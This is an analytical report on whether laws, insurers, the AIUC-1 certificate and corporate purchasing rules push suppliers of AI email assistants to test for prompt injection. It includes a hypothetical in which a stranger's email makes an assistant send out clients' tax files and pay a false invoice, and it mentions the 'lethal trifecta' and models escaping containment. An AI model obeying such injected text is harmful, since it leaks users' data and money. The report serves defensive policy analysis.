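Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published the draft in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compare it with the FRONTIER Act.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can evaluate a developer | Assessors that the Commerce Department has licensed | Evaluators that register with the department and certify themselves |
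| Who decides how to test | The assessor proposes methods and the department must approve them | The evaluator; the department can't set standards |
| Deadline for reporting an imminent catastrophic risk | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| How the government can block a model | The Commerce Secretary issues an order that takes effect on delivery | The department must persuade a federal court |
| State laws on frontier AI | Mostly overridden | Mostly overridden |

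Both bills let the developer pay its evaluator, so licensing is the more important difference between them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicts that, without licensing, evaluators will compete to offer the cheapest, least bothersome audit. The Delve allegations and the cheap end of the SOC 2 market suggest he is right to worry. Licensing would give evaluators a reason to resist a client's wishes, because they could lose their business by approving weak safeguards, though the conflict of interest would remain.

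Anthropic's version would have the court decide every question about blocking a model without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. A developer could reasonably reply that courts protect companies from an administration that wants to punish them, but a court case takes time, and the draft applies only when a catastrophe is imminent.

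Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft bill put existing policy ideas into legal language and didn't include everything the company wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He also said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. Hashim is critical of the draft but thinks it improves on the FRONTIER Act in its security rules for AI companies and its handling of models that escape containment.

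### What the bills would mean for an email assistant

Neither proposal would require the supplier of an ordinary email assistant to test it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that only builds on another developer's model would normally fall below the size thresholds. The Commerce Department could raise those thresholds by regulation but couldn't lower them. This is deliberate, since Rep. Obernolte's office presents the bill as a way to spare smaller companies red tape.

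Prompt injection could still come up in an assessment of a very large developer. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack or theft that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, if the damage exceeds $1 billion. Someone who hijacked agents at thousands of companies at once might cause that much damage, so an assessor would have good reason to ask how easily strangers can use text to take over the developer's agents. But the damage from a flaw like EchoLeak would fall far short of the threshold.

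Any effect is also some way off. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that by mid-September none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor. If the FRONTIER Act became law in January 2027, the department would have 180 days to write its licensing rules. Very large developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an assessor. If the department took the full 180 days, the developers' deadline would fall in July 2028 at the earliest.

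The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on audits, transparency and incident reports for frontier AI but leave consumer-protection law in place, according to BillTrack50. So states could probably still bring cases like California's, and the maker of an email assistant would still have to be careful about what it promised.

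## Insurers' exclusions and underwriting questions on AI

Even if no law requires testing, an insurer could refuse to cover the supplier of an email assistant until the supplier tests it for prompt injection. But in 2025 and 2026, many American insurers prepared to stop paying for AI losses, which would leave them little reason to require such tests.

### Excluding AI losses, covering them or staying silent

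An insurer can add an exclusion, a clause that removes AI losses from a policy, cover those losses by name, or leave its old wording unchanged. The old wording may cover AI losses without mentioning them, which the industry calls silent coverage, but the policyholder won't know until it makes a claim.

In September 2026 Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research institute RAND published a study of the policy forms that insurers file with state regulators. According to Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings*, they found all three approaches, sometimes at the same insurer for different kinds of policy, and the silent group was the largest. Its size is less certain than that of the excluding group, because the researchers identified the excluding insurers from the filings but inferred the silent ones by elimination.

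Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Carrier Management (2026) that older liability policies may cover AI losses simply because nothing in them excludes AI. But RAND concluded that the lack of any mention of AI also makes a dispute more likely. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports an estimate by the insurance start-up AIUC that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI comes from policies that don't mention AI, and is largely unpriced. If that is even roughly right, most insurers carry a risk they have never asked their customers about. AIUC sells insurance that explicitly covers AI, so it gains if buyers worry about policies that don't mention it.

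The market for insurance that explicitly covers AI is still small. Munich Re insures companies against an AI system's errors, bias and privacy violations, among other things, and the start-up Armilla sells policies of up to $25 million. In March 2024 the cyber insurer Coalition added policy wording to cover security failures involving AI and fraudulent payment instructions, including those that use faked voices or video.

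### The exclusion forms

Most American insurers use standard policy forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. According to RAND, more than 80% of American property and casualty policies use ISO's forms. In January 2026, three optional ISO exclusions for generative AI became available. All three apply to general liability insurance, the basic policy that pays when a business injures someone or damages their property.

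The broadest form, CG 40 47, removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. CG 40 48 removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes coverage for injuries and damage caused by a company's products or finished work. The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content, such as text or code (Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*), which clearly includes an email assistant.

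For the exclusion to apply, the loss only has to arise out of generative AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes) gives the example of a builder who uses AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job and could lose cover for a later claim about that job.

These three ISO forms matter less for prompt injection than the attention they have received suggests. Attackers mostly use prompt injection to steal files or money, and a business would usually claim for those losses under a cyber, technology errors or crime policy. The forms don't change any of those policies.

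In 2025, the insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an exclusion that bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Berkley wrote it for directors' liability, fiduciary liability, and errors and omissions policies, the last of which cover customers' claims that a company's product or service failed them. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, Gregory Allen objects that a plaintiff could strip a company of its cover just by mentioning AI in the complaint. RAND found that the exclusion also applies to a company's AI vendors, its staff training and its public statements about AI. A supplier of an AI email assistant with this clause in its errors and omissions policy would have almost no cover for its main product, and Berkley would have no financial reason to ask whether anyone had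 tested the assistant.

More exclusions may follow. In July 2026 Verisk confirmed that it was working on forms for agentic AI. CSIS says in one place that Verisk is drafting the forms and in another that it is considering them, so they may have been at an early stage.

### Filed, approved and in use

An insurer usually has to file a new form with each state before using it, but it doesn't have to use a form it has filed. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big “I”, calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool" that an underwriter may attach to some customers' policies and leave off others.

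More than 60 insurance groups have filed AI exclusions. Phillips (2026), in *Viewpoint*, notes that some have not put them into effect. AIG, for example, got permission to use one but said it had no current plans to do so.

CSIS cites a news report from April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. But Insuraviews, a company that analyses filings, found an approval rate of just over 41% for January to April, with under 1% rejected. Many of the remaining filings were probably still under review. Both counts suggest that regulators rarely reject filings. Insuraviews found that their reasons for doing so included overly broad wording and missing definitions of generative AI.

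The insurance marketplace Trades Coverage counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. These records don't show how many policies carry an exclusion, because an insurer that files three forms in 40 states could create 120 records without attaching any of the forms to a policy, and a single record could apply to thousands of customers. The data therefore don't fully support the headline of Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. RAND had no figures on how many insurers had adopted the ISO forms, and Joe Lam, who helped write them at Verisk, said in July that he didn't know either.

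### What an insurer can't see

In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, assessed generative AI against nine standard criteria for insurability. It found that AI clearly failed three and strained five. CSIS's two lists of the failures differ on one of the three, but both include information asymmetry and the size of the largest possible loss.

Information asymmetry means that the customer knows its own risk better than the insurer does. The supplier of an email assistant knows which model it uses, which tools it has connected and how often prompt injections worked in its own tests. If the insurer knows none of this, it has to charge careful and careless suppliers about the same. The careful ones may decide the policy is poor value, which leaves the insurer with the riskier customers. Economists call this adverse selection. Insurers also face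 moral hazard.

In mid-2025, the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market. It reported that underwriters collected little data on AI use and that it wasn't always clear whether a customer used AI at all.

A prompt-injection test can narrow the gap between what a supplier and its insurer know, provided that the insurer has some say in the testing. A supplier still knows more than its insurer if it commissions three tests and submits only the best report, or if it chooses a weak attacker for the test. The insurer would learn more by choosing the tester or asking for every report from the past year.

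### Why a test doesn't make losses independent

Insurance works because most customers don't have a loss in the same year. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers can't afford an AI provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". RAND lists ways this could happen, including an attack that works on many AI systems at once and a failure in one model that thousands of companies use.

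Suppose an insurer covers n companies, each with probability p of a loss in a given year, and the correlation between any two companies' losses is ρ. The number of losses is np on average, and its standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical year strays from the average, is

√( np(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) )

With 10,000 companies and a 1% chance of loss each, the insurer expects 100 losses a year. If the losses are independent, ρ is zero and the standard deviation is about 10, so a year with more than 130 losses would be very rare. A correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation to about 100. If all the companies use one model and always fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and all 10,000 claims in the other. At $100,000 per claim, the average cost is $10 million a year in all three cases, but in the last one the insurer needs access to $1 billion.

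Suppose better testing halves each company's chance of a loss. The average cost halves too, so the insurer can reduce its premiums. If the companies still fail together, the $1 billion loss comes once in 200 years instead of once in 100, but it is just as large. Testing could even hide this shared risk. If every supplier passes the same public list of attacks, the insurer may see 10,000 good results that all depend on nobody finding a new attack on the shared model.

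An insurer worried about correlated losses should care more about controls outside the model, such as a block on outgoing mail, than about a small difference in attack success rates, because those controls don't depend on the shared model. It can also cap its payouts. CSIS puts the highest coverage limits on specialist AI policies at $25 million to $50 million per customer.

### One injection loss under three policies

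In a hypothetical case, an accountancy firm lets an AI assistant read its mail, open client files and pay invoices. A stranger's email makes the assistant send 300 clients' tax documents to an outside address and pay a false invoice for $60,000. The firm has a cyber policy and a crime policy, and the assistant's supplier has a technology errors and omissions policy.

The firm would probably try its cyber policy first, for the cost of informing its clients and dealing with their claims. Cover under many such policies depends on unauthorised access to a computer system. The firm can argue that a criminal obtained files he had no right to see, but the insurer can reply that nobody broke in, because the assistant opened the files with permissions the firm had given it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this question as an example of silent coverage.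 The policy's definition of "user" could also matter if it includes only employees and contractors. Coalition's added wording, which deals directly with AI-related security failures, would put the firm in a better position.

The supplier's errors policy would apply if the firm claimed that the assistant was defective. Leung and colleagues note that these policies often exclude or under-insure AI that a company built itself, and a clause like Berkley's would remove the cover. The supplier's contract may also limit the firm's claim to a very small sum. OpenAI's standard business terms, for example, limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Under the same limit, a firm that paid the assistant's supplier $3,000 a year could usually recover no more than $3,000. The supplier's insurer would then have little reason to demand a test unless it feared that many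 customers would claim at once.

Only the crime policy is meant to cover the stolen $60,000. Crime insurance commonly covers payments that a fraudster tricks an employee into making, but here the fraudster tricked software. The insurer could argue that the firm's system made a payment it was authorised to make. Leung and colleagues describe a similar dispute over whether AI-generated content counts as a "direct" communication under these policies. According to CSIS, most companies don't have a separate crime policy.

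Leung and colleagues used public material to compare 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations. They found a visible position in 461, of which 243 were cover, 127 silence and 91 exclusion. The researchers counted a threat as covered if a product page named it, even if they hadn't seen the policy, and they treat their figure for cover as an upper bound.

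They also coded what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent can read private data, receives text from strangers and can send information out. The firm's assistant does all three. No product in the study expressly covered or excluded this combination, and as far as Leung and colleagues could tell from public material, no insurer yet priced it. They think a company should remove one of the three abilities before it relies on insurance, and that underwriters should consider the design when they choose customers and set conditions.

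### Do insurers require prompt-injection tests?

Some security vendors say in blog posts that insurers now attach riders (extra conditions) requiring evidence of red teaming. These vendors sell red teaming, so their posts are weak evidence. An application form requesting a test report, or a policy that makes cover depend on one, would be much stronger evidence.

The public accounts of the market don't show that such a demand is common. CSIS says AI has no equivalent of the questionnaires that cyber insurers turned into a checklist for companies' security. The table lists the conditions these accounts do describe.

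| Insurer | What it asks for | Kind of demand |
|---|---|---|
| Beazley | Answers to structured questions about AI governance | Process |
| QBE, for fines under the EU's AI Act | Proof of compliance with the Act's governance framework | Mainly process |
| Munich Re, for AI performance | An agreed target for accuracy or errors; it pays if the system misses the target | Result, but not for resistance to attack |
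| Testudo | No "invasive, time-consuming audits", according to its launch plans | None known |
| AIUC | The AIUC-1 certificate, with outside evaluations every quarter | Test |

Beazley's questions are a condition of cover, so its customers have to take them seriously. But a supplier could describe a sensible approval process for new AI tools without ever having tested its assistant against attacks. The QBE condition, which the newsletter aicentral describes in *The coverage gap*, would add little for an ordinary email assistant, because the AI Act imposes few duties on products that aren't high-risk.

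Munich Re's policy shows that an insurer can base coverage on a measured result. The policy suits a model whose accuracy declines as real-world conditions change. A similar policy for prompt injection would be harder to write, because Munich Re and its customer would first have to agree on what kind of attacker to assume.

AIUC requires tests and sells insurance based on them, while the larger insurers in the table ask about governance or performance. An underwriter may well ask a large AI supplier for its red-team reports during negotiations, but outsiders would not hear about it. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers may narrow AI cover through application questions and definitions instead of an obvious exclusion. Suppliers have reason to read those questions carefully, because they could lose the whole policy over a false answer, as International Control Services did.

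Insurers do ask harder questions about other AI risks. Leung and colleagues report that underwriters of employment policies demand documented controls against bias, a risk that has already led to lawsuits over hiring software.

Prompt injection has produced few visible claims. RAND examined 713 public incidents involving generative AI, and 599 of them concerned misinformation and deepfakes. Of 249 lawsuits, 150 accused developers of violating intellectual property or training their models improperly. Companies that only use AI barely appear in the data, according to *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026). These sources probably miss many injection attacks, because a company may never notice that its assistant leaked a file or may choose not to publicise the leak. But an insurer that sees no claims has little reason to annoy its customers by requiring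 a security test. Cyber insurers began to insist on multi-factor authentication only after ransomware had cost them a great deal.

### Whether exclusions end the pressure to test

CSIS argues that insurers are regulating AI "by withdrawal". On this view, every AI exclusion removes somebody who might have asked for a test.

However, the company left without cover may become more careful, because it has to pay for its own losses. That should hold for a large firm with a lot to lose. A small supplier might not have the money to compensate hundreds of customers, so it could go out of business and leave them with most of the cost. A supplier that doesn't know about its exclusion has no reason to change its behavior. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, in *Broad AI Exclusions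 in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

The opposing view is that conditional cover follows exclusion, as it did with cyber insurance. Once a general policy no longer covers a risk, customers have a reason to buy a separate policy, and its seller can set terms. In July 2025, National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* already credited exclusions with prompting new AI cover. Insuraviews expects some insurers to keep blanket exclusions and others to restore cover for AI use that the customer discloses and an outsider can audit. Clauses that restore cover would be a natural place to require a security test. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, quoted by CSIS, think fears that AI is uninsurable will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", partly because existing policies already pay some AI claims.

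Insurers have clearly begun excluding AI losses, but separate policies to replace the lost cover are patchy. Trades Coverage found no standalone policy from state-regulated insurers restoring the cover that building contractors lose to AI exclusions. By contrast, separate cyber insurance was already on sale when ISO excluded cyber losses from general policies. CSIS estimates that cyber cover took about 20 years to become an ordinary product.

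New cover may also come without demanding conditions. Testudo expected the exclusions to bring it customers and advertised that it required no burdensome audits. Big “I” describes the insurance market as softening, so insurers have less power to insist on an expensive test than when they imposed multi-factor authentication.

Exclusions alone are therefore unlikely to lead to testing. A run of expensive claims from prompt injection attacks would probably do more, because insurers would then have losses to explain and a reason to agree on what to ask applicants.

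### CSIS's proposal for licensed verifiers

CSIS wants governments to close the information gap by licensing independent verification organisations. A verifier would test an AI system against measurable standards, and insurers could rely on the findings instead of sending their own experts to every customer. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea, paid for the CSIS report.

Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 that lets the state license up to five verifiers in a pilot from July 2027. The state will decide which harms the verifiers should prevent, and the verifiers will develop the technical criteria. Companies that choose to take part and pass can use the result as evidence if someone sues them. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the scheme covers AI systems in use as well as the largest developers' models, so the supplier of an email assistant could apply.

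A bill in Ohio, still in committee in August, would go further and presume that a verified company isn't liable for the kind of harm the verifier checked. This would make verification a less clear sign of security to insurers. An insurer might offer the company a discount because victims would find it harder to win in court, even if attackers succeeded just as often as before.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, objects that companies would pick and pay their own verifiers, as banks shopped for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that verifiers would need a licence and that the Connecticut and Ohio measures ban their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Verifiers would still want to keep their clients, as would the FRONTIER Act's assessors. Letting the insurer choose the verifier would deal with that, since the insurer loses money if the verifier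 is careless.

CSIS also proposes a national database of AI incidents, which would give insurers some of the loss figures they lack. It argues that companies can share AI incidents more freely than ordinary security flaws, because a report of an error such as a wrong medical code doesn't help attackers. That is true of many AI errors but not of prompt injection. The text that made one assistant send out a file may work on another assistant built on the same model, and its supplier may have no complete fix. A database could keep the attack text confidential and publish the type of product, the tool involved and the cost of the loss, which is most of what an insurer needs to set a price.

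## AIUC-1, a certificate that joins testing to insurance

CSIS wants licensed verifiers to test AI systems so that insurers can rely on the results. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the start-up that employs Cristian Trout, already runs a private scheme of this kind. In 2025 it launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. It tests agents against the standard and issues certificates that can help suppliers get insurance.

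### What the standard requires

AIUC-1 has six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Limebear counts 51 requirements in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, a guide from the voice-AI company ElevenLabs. Each requirement is a goal, such as preventing an agent from taking unauthorised actions, and comes with controls, the measures a supplier can take to meet it. Half of the 130 controls are mandatory and half are optional. The requirements that apply to an agent depend on what it can do, so a voice agent faces some tests that a text-only agent doesn't.

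The text of the July 2026 release is in AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from many countries. The table shows the requirements that matter most for prompt injection.

| Requirement | Main measures | Who carries them out |
|---|---|---|
| B001, adversarial robustness | Red teaming, prompt injection attempts, simulated malicious tool use | Outside tester, at least quarterly |
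| B002, detecting hostile input | Alerts for signs of injection, records of suspected attacks | Supplier |
| B006, unauthorised actions | Access only to approved services, alerts when the agent tries to reach others | Supplier |
| C002, testing before deployment | Tests and a sign-off before significant changes | Supplier |
| D003, unsafe tool calls | Approved tools only, checks on each command, caps on use and transactions | Supplier |
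| D004, testing of tool calls | Attempts to make the agent exceed its permissions | Outside tester, at least quarterly |

None of these requirements sets a pass mark. Under B001, the supplier must keep secure records of the tests and have a process for acting on the findings, for example by giving each one an owner and a deadline that reflects its severity. B001 does not limit how many attacks may succeed, set a minimum number of attempts or require the tester to adapt an attack after it fails. Limebear mentions pass and fail rates for each category of risk, and a certificate "upon passing", so AIUC presumably applies some threshold. A buyer would need to know that threshold to interpret the certificate.

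D003 is probably the most useful requirement for the email assistant because it concerns limits outside the model. But the assistant has to send mail, so sending would be an approved tool, and an injected command to forward a file could stay within those limits. Asking a person to approve each sensitive action would often stop the attack, but AIUC treats that control as supplemental. A supplier could therefore hold the certificate and still let its assistant send files without asking the user.

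The certificate lasts 12 months. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a vendor's glossary entry, says the agent needs technical testing at least every three months to keep it. That is four times as often as the card payment standard's basic schedule requires. But a supplier could still adopt and drop a model between two outside tests, since Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 after ten weeks.

The supplier's own tests are meant to fill that gap. The supplier must decide which changes need formal approval, including a new model, a material change to the system prompt and the removal of a safeguard, and must test them before deployment. AIUC-1 therefore clearly requires a test when the language model changes, a case that is hard to classify under the Cyber Resilience Act, but the supplier may run that test itself.

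AIUC can also update the standard every quarter. Certificates issued six months apart may therefore reflect different tests, so a buyer should ask which version each supplier was certified against.

### ElevenLabs, from scoping to certificate

ElevenLabs sells a platform on which other companies build voice agents for customer support, sales and scheduling. On 11 February 2026, ElevenLabs (2026) announced that it was the first company with an insurance policy for voice agents backed by AIUC-1.

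*What is AIUC-1* (Sigman, 2026) describes how a supplier gets the certificate, which usually takes four to eight weeks. Sigman works for Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited. The supplier first chooses which agents to submit, typically starting with the riskiest, such as those that handle the most sensitive data. AIUC's staff then collect the supplier's policies, technical documents and testing procedures, identify what is missing, and help fix the gaps, which can involve rewriting policies or changing the software.

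AIUC then attacks the agent as it runs in production. ElevenLabs reports that its agents underwent 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, with scenarios based on real failures ranging from made-up answers to prompt injection. The company says the tests confirmed that its agents are robust, but its announcement omits how many tests the agents failed and how many involved prompt injection.

If AIUC divided the tests evenly, each category had about 417. Even if every injection attempt had failed, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.7%. Lowering that bound to 0.06% would require 5,000 independent injection attempts, all of them failures.

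In the last stage, an outside auditor examines the evidence. Sensiba, an accounting firm that does this work, says the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs. BSI, another audit firm, says it audits governance, policies, processes and operational controls. The process goes further than a SOC 2 audit because someone has attacked the agent before the auditor signs.

Accounts differ on who decides whether to issue the certificate. Limebear writes that the auditor does, while AIUC says that it issues the certificate itself after reviewing the assessment. If a certified agent later failed badly, its customers would want to know whose judgement had been wrong.

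Companies that build agents on ElevenLabs' platform need their own certificates, but ElevenLabs says they start with up to 75% of the requirements already met. The Italian property site Immobiliare.it took four weeks to certify an agent that answers enquiries, and spent less than two hours of engineering time configuring the tests. This suggests that certification can take little work for a small supplier on a well-prepared platform. These figures don't show how much effort AIUC put into attacking the agent.

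### Who pays when an insured agent fails

The ElevenLabs policy covers the actions of agents that the company's customers deploy, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. The covered harms include data leaks and financial losses caused by made-up answers, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist.

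If a prompt injection made an agent reveal customer records, the loss would probably count as a data leak. It is less clear whether the insurance would cover the loss if the injection made the agent pay a criminal, because the published descriptions don't mention theft. The accountancy firm that lost $60,000 to a false invoice would want to check the policy wording before relying on this insurance.

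AIUC arranges the insurance, but other insurers appear to carry most or all of the risk. Kvist calls them "leading insurers" and TBPN Digest calls them traditional insurers, but neither names them. According to the digest, AIUC had raised $15 million by February, which would not be enough to pay many large claims. ElevenLabs' announcement also leaves out the policy's limit, premium and exclusions. CSIS puts the largest specialist AI policies at $25 million to $50 million, which gives a rough ceiling, but the ElevenLabs policy may be much smaller.

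No payouts under AIUC-1 policies are publicly known, which is unsurprising because the policies are new. Outsiders therefore can't yet tell how the insurers interpret the cover or whether the tests predict losses. A large disputed claim would reveal more about both than further simulations would.

### Uptake, and the combination with SOC 2

Several other companies obtained certificates in 2026. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI tools to auditors, announced one in May. The app-building company Lovable and the accounting firm KPMG followed in August. In November, Bramwell (2026) reported that BlackLine, which sells accounting software, had also obtained one.

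Most of these announcements describe the certificate holder as the first in its category: the first voice-AI company, the first AI platform for audit and advisory work, the first of the Big Four accounting firms and the first "agentic financial operations platform". The certificate is probably not yet common, since so many holders can still be first.

The amount of testing also varies. KPMG's certificate covers one named platform and was issued after just over 900 tests, less than a sixth of the number ElevenLabs reported. KPMG's platform may have fewer functions to test, but a buyer can't assume that two certified products have faced similar attacks.

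In October 2026 the AICPA, which governs SOC 2, gave AIUC-1 a much larger potential market by launching a joint offering with AIUC. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1 for AI agents.

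The combination includes testing the product by attacking it, which SOC 2 does not. It could also spread quickly, because many suppliers already pay for a SOC 2 report every year and their customers know how to ask for one. Accounting firms can now sell those suppliers another service, which gives the firms a reason to recommend it. Sensiba (2026), which had held provisional accreditation for AIUC-1, announced full accreditation on 4 November.

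BlackLine received its certificate a month after the joint offering. Certification takes at least four weeks, so BlackLine had probably started before the announcement, which makes its certificate weak evidence of new demand.

The AICPA is also revising the criteria that SOC 2 auditors use. The public can comment until 15 January 2027 (isaacobannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). Suppliers would have a strong reason to obtain AIUC-1 certificates if the final criteria required evidence about AI agents. If AIUC-1 stays an optional addition, demand will depend on whether buyers ask for it by name.

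A joint product could also make the evidence harder to interpret. The SOC 2 part might cover the supplier's whole cloud service while the AIUC-1 part covers only one of the supplier's five agents. A buyer who reads only the first page could easily miss the difference in scope.

### Does selling insurance keep the testing honest?

AIUC responds to doubts about its independence by saying that it would suffer from a bad test. Reinsurance News quotes the company as saying that the price and availability of cover depend directly on audit results, so safer systems get better terms. If AIUC passed a dangerous agent, the insurance business would charge too little and then face the claims. A SOC 2 auditor, by contrast, collects its fee and usually loses nothing when a client is breached.

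Lenny Zeltser, a security executive who has written about compliance certificates for years, is more sceptical. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, he points out that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance they make possible. He cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. As with SOC 2, the supplier also chooses its auditor.

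Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit rating agencies, as Gabriel Weil does with licensed verifiers. AIUC seems to accept part of this comparison, since TBPN Digest reports that AIUC modelled its standard on SOC 2 and on the ratings of Moody's, a credit rating agency.

The process Sigman describes creates another conflict of interest. AIUC's staff help a supplier repair its safeguards and then test whether they work, so a poor result would reflect partly on the staff's own advice. ElevenLabs contributes to the standard's requirements for voice agents, under which its own product is certified, so it has an interest in keeping them easy. There are still good reasons for both practices, since AIUC knows what its tests check and ElevenLabs knows how voice agents fail.

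The founders' reply depends on how much of each loss AIUC would bear. If other insurers pay the claims and AIUC earns fees and commission, a lenient test could be profitable for AIUC for years before those insurers noticed and withdrew. If AIUC shares the losses, its incentive to test strictly is much stronger. The public descriptions of the ElevenLabs policy don't include the split, which would be among the most useful facts AIUC could publish.

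The reply is also weaker for companies that hold a certificate but buy no policy. If such a company's agent fails, the insurers lose nothing directly, and AIUC still gains a customer and another well-known name. The main restraint on AIUC would be damage to its reputation, as it is for any other certifier.

Even an insurer that bears the whole loss can protect itself through exclusions, limits and premiums instead of a harder test. It also needs accurate test results only for its own use. AIUC could learn that one agent is much weaker than another, charge the weaker agent's supplier twice as much and still give both agents the same certificate, so buyers could not tell from the certificate which was weaker.

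Insurance therefore gives AIUC a stronger reason than a SOC 2 auditor has to find out how secure a product is, but not necessarily a reason to tell buyers. A buyer can partly address this by asking how much cover the supplier has for prompt injection. An insurer that agrees to cover losses of up to $10 million is risking money on its judgement, whereas a certificate without a policy gives buyers no such evidence.

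AIUC discloses its commercial interest in outside testing. It also told the Financial Stability Board that relying on a few testing companies or methods could create "correlated false confidence". This warning applies to AIUC too. If many insurers relied on its tests and those tests missed one kind of attack, the insurers would all underprice the same risk.

### Which agent the certificate covers

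Zeltser's other main concern is scope. He says AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides what counts as one, which agent to certify, and which tools and data to include. A company could get a genuine certificate for the version of its email assistant that only drafts replies, then sell customers the version that also pays invoices. The certificate would not cover payments, the assistant's riskiest function.

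AIUC largely agrees that a supplier's certificate can't settle this. It told the Financial Stability Board that such certificates don't by themselves show that a bank has configured and controlled a particular AI system properly, and recommended that banks reassess a system after changes to its model, prompts, tools or permissions. This advice would also help other buyers.

Zeltser advises buyers to find out exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He also warns that documents alone can satisfy some controls in the safety and society domains. The standard's wording supports him on the society domain, where suppliers can "implement or document" protections against misuse of their agents for cyberattacks. His warning applies less widely in the safety domain,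 where several requirements call for outside tests.

His overall view is moderately favourable. He would treat the report behind the certificate as useful evidence that somebody tested controls specific to agents, and he expects its value to become clearer as auditors compete and buyers learn what to check. For prompt injection, that evidence is already better than a SOC 2 report that doesn't mention the agent, but less informative than a full test report that gives the attack success rate and test conditions.

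### The comparison with Underwriters Laboratories

Insurers have helped create a trusted testing organisation before. In 1894 the engineer William Henry Merrill, with backing from fire insurers, opened a laboratory in Chicago to test electrical equipment, which was then a new and poorly understood cause of fires. It became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which wrote safety standards, charged manufacturers for tests and let approved products carry its mark. A certificate can therefore still have value when the same organisation writes the standard and charges for the tests, as AIUC does.

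But UL did not sell insurance, and its early backers were insurers who would all pay for fires if its tests were too easy. UL's task was also simpler, because a manufacturer could keep making an approved lamp to the same design, and UL's inspectors could visit the factory to check that it did. By contrast, an AI agent can change with every new model or tool, and criminals can change their attacks after the test. AIUC can respond to those changes by testing more often, but to match UL's independence it would have to let a company that sells no insurance run the tests.

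## What enterprise buyers ask of AI suppliers

AIUC's tests are voluntary, but a large customer can refuse to buy from a supplier that declines them, so purchasing rules could do much to spread security testing. Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, publish their rules for suppliers. Microsoft's current rules for AI suppliers don't mention prompt injection by name, and neither do the changes JPMorgan made to its rules in December 2025.

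### Microsoft's rules for its own suppliers

Microsoft sets data protection requirements for suppliers that handle its personal or confidential data, or that use AI in their work for it. It added a section on AI in October 2024. That version required suppliers to have "Red Teaming of AI Systems" and to address vulnerabilities before deployment (Microsoft, 2024).

In practice, Microsoft was asking for a process, although this requirement sounds like a demand for a test. Microsoft lists the evidence it will accept beside each requirement, and here it wanted documents showing that "Red Teaming processes are in place" and that the supplier had addressed the vulnerabilities. It didn't specify who should attack the system, for how long or with what kinds of attack. The maker of an email assistant could have complied with a written procedure and a list of resolved problems.

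Schellman's *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026) reports that Microsoft removed even that requirement from the version due to take effect on 30 March 2026, about 17 months after introducing it and nine months after fixing EchoLeak in its own Copilot. Schellman, which sells assessments against these rules, describes most of the changes as consolidation and gives no reason for this one.

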